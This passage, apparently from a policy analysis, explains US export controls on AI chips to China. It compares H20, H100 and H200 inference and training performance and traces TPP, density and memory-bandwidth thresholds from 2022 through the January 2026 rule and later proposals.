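Long prompts put the H20 at a bigger disadvantage. Processing an 8,192-token prompt takes at least 4.1 seconds on the H20 and 0.62 seconds on the H100. The H20 then generates each output token about 3.4 milliseconds faster, so with one user it catches up after about 1,000 output tokens. It is better suited to long reasoning than to short answers about long documents, unless most of the document is already in the KV cache.

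Which chip is faster can depend on how many are used. One H20 has room for the model and 18 users with 8,192-token texts, and can generate up to 770 tokens per second for them in total. One H100 has room for only seven such users and can generate up to 297 tokens per second for them. But if eight chips of the same kind pool their memory and exchange data with no delay, H100s can generate up to 17,800 tokens per second and H20s up to 14,800. The weights then take up only a small share of the memory, and the H20s can hold so many users that arithmetic speed limits their output.

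Few measurements have been published. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that one of NVIDIA's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference, close to the H20's 19% advantage in bandwidth. Wccftech's 28% deficit comes from a single synthetic benchmark, which may not resemble a language model. Even that deficit is much smaller than the 85% difference in TPP.

### The thresholds of October 2023

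The first US controls, in October 2022, combined a limit on processing power with a limit on the speed of the links between chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, they rested on the assumption that AI capability comes from raw processing power and the ability to connect many chips. NVIDIA designed chips for China that stayed under the link limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that one of them, the H800, a slightly modified H100, was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

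The 2023 rule dropped the link limit. In its place, the bureau added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could simply combine a larger number of small chips. The thresholds for data-centre chips going to China were:

| TPP | Performance density | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence needed, normally refused |
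| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller must notify the bureau, which can object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller must notify the bureau, which can object |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 and puts it just inside the strictest category.

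The H20 falls just outside all four thresholds. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density is 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. The H100, whose die is the same size, has a density of 19.4. SemiAnalysis described the new chips as perfectly straddling the line. The thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could give the H20 more than the H100 had.

The bureau wrote that it had revised the thresholds to make sure they covered chips for AI training. The H20's low TPP is a handicap for training, since it needs at least 6.7 times as long as an H100 for the same compute-bound work. A buyer can make up for this by using more chips, but this costs more and the chips must exchange more data.

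### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

The government later restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory itself, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* calls critical for AI. The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025. On 9 April, the government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to a company filing. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two.

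The H100's memory is slower than the H20's, so a bandwidth test set at the H20's level would let the H100 through unless it were used alongside the TPP thresholds. The government said it restricted H20 sales because of the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes the institute's claim that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. Both arguments were about large installations, although the H20's advantage over the H100 is in inference.

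In late July 2025 the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as Fortune (2025) reported, and began reviewing licence applications, though it kept the licence requirement. On its 27 August earnings call (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), NVIDIA told investors that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not shipped any H20s under them. According to VectorShift's summary of the call, officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring this.

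On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy the H200 and similar chips. JD Supra reports that the government would take a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now considers applications case by case if the chip has

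- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

DRAM here includes high-bandwidth memory, so the two limits apply to the hardware inputs of the roofline bound. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, a chip at both limits could generate at most 94 tokens per second for one sequence, and its arithmetic ceiling would be about 18,900 tokens per second. The H200 passes both tests, while the GB200 chip fails both.

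The size of this concession depends on the measure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, points out that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Its memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high. The sixfold figure is the one that matters for compute-bound work such as training.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States already when the bureau published the rule, and the total TPP that the seller ships to China may be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and check its TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity against the application, although the rule sets no limit on the last two.

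### One number, two numbers or a model of each chip

TPP is easy to administer. The bureau uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims, so anyone with a datasheet can check the result, and software improvements do not change it. TPP also matches the purpose of limiting training. However, companies complained that the 2022 version could be calculated in several ways, and the 2023 rule settled how to count multiply-accumulate operations and sparse matrices. One commenter had warned that only a small group of people could understand the 2022 rule, and another that simpler controls work better.

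If a rule limits only one number, manufacturers can improve whatever that number leaves out, as NVIDIA did with the H20. The January 2026 rule adds a limit on memory bandwidth, which is also on the datasheet and which a laboratory can test, so its two limits are not much harder to apply than one.

A measure of actual inference performance would be much harder to apply, because a regulator would have to choose a model, text length, batch size and number of chips. These choices can reverse the ranking of the H20 and the H100, as the comparison of one chip with eight shows. Li's index for Epoch AI avoids the problem by fixing one workload, which suits studying trends better than setting a legal threshold. Benchmark results also change with software, so a kernel update could make a chip subject to controls.

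A 2026 proposal would go further and abandon the search for a single measure. According to the proposal, peak figures are a poor guide to the compute available to AI systems. Well-optimised training typically reaches 35 to 50% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate, and less-optimised work only 10 to 20%. Operators can also raise utilisation without changing either peak figure, for example by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Under the proposal, researchers would track each type of chip separately, including GPUs, SRAM chips and wafer-scale chips. For each type, they would record the current bottlenecks in its design, manufacture and use, and estimate how much faster it would become if one of them were removed.

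This would help forecasters more than licensing officials. The proposal has no published method yet, and low utilisation is a weaker objection to a legal limit than to a forecast, because a regulator who wants to know the most a buyer could do with a chip needs its peak performance, which better software can't exceed. The proposal also misstates the export rules. It treats chips below the two limits of January 2026 as free of controls, although they still need a licence. It cites the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped each country's total TPP, as if it were in effect, but the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind the rule, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes.

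One reply to the proposal still favours a single measure, but a better one than TPP, which would count how much uncertainty about the result a calculation removes. TPP gives a 64-bit operation 16 times the weight of a 4-bit one, even if the numbers involved would fit in 4 bits. However, a measure of uncertainty removed depends on the data, so a chip would not have one fixed rating for actual work.

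US Representative John Moolenaar has suggested instead keeping export limits just ahead of what Chinese companies can make themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Officials would have to keep estimating how good Chinese chips are, and would still need to decide whether to compare arithmetic, bandwidth or both.

The proposal is strongest on SRAM chips. The January 2026 rule limits only DRAM bandwidth, not the bandwidth of memory built into the processor. Each chip in NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX reads its SRAM at about 156 TB/s, 24 times the DRAM limit. Its TPP is about 9,800 if NVIDIA's arithmetic rate refers to 8-bit numbers, less than half the TPP limit. The requirement that a chip was already on sale may exclude this one, but the same gap would remain for any SRAM chip that met that requirement. Counting all on-chip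 memory would not work, because ordinary GPUs also have very fast caches. The H100's cache holds only about 50 MB, so a rule would need a minimum capacity to tell a cache from memory that stores the model.
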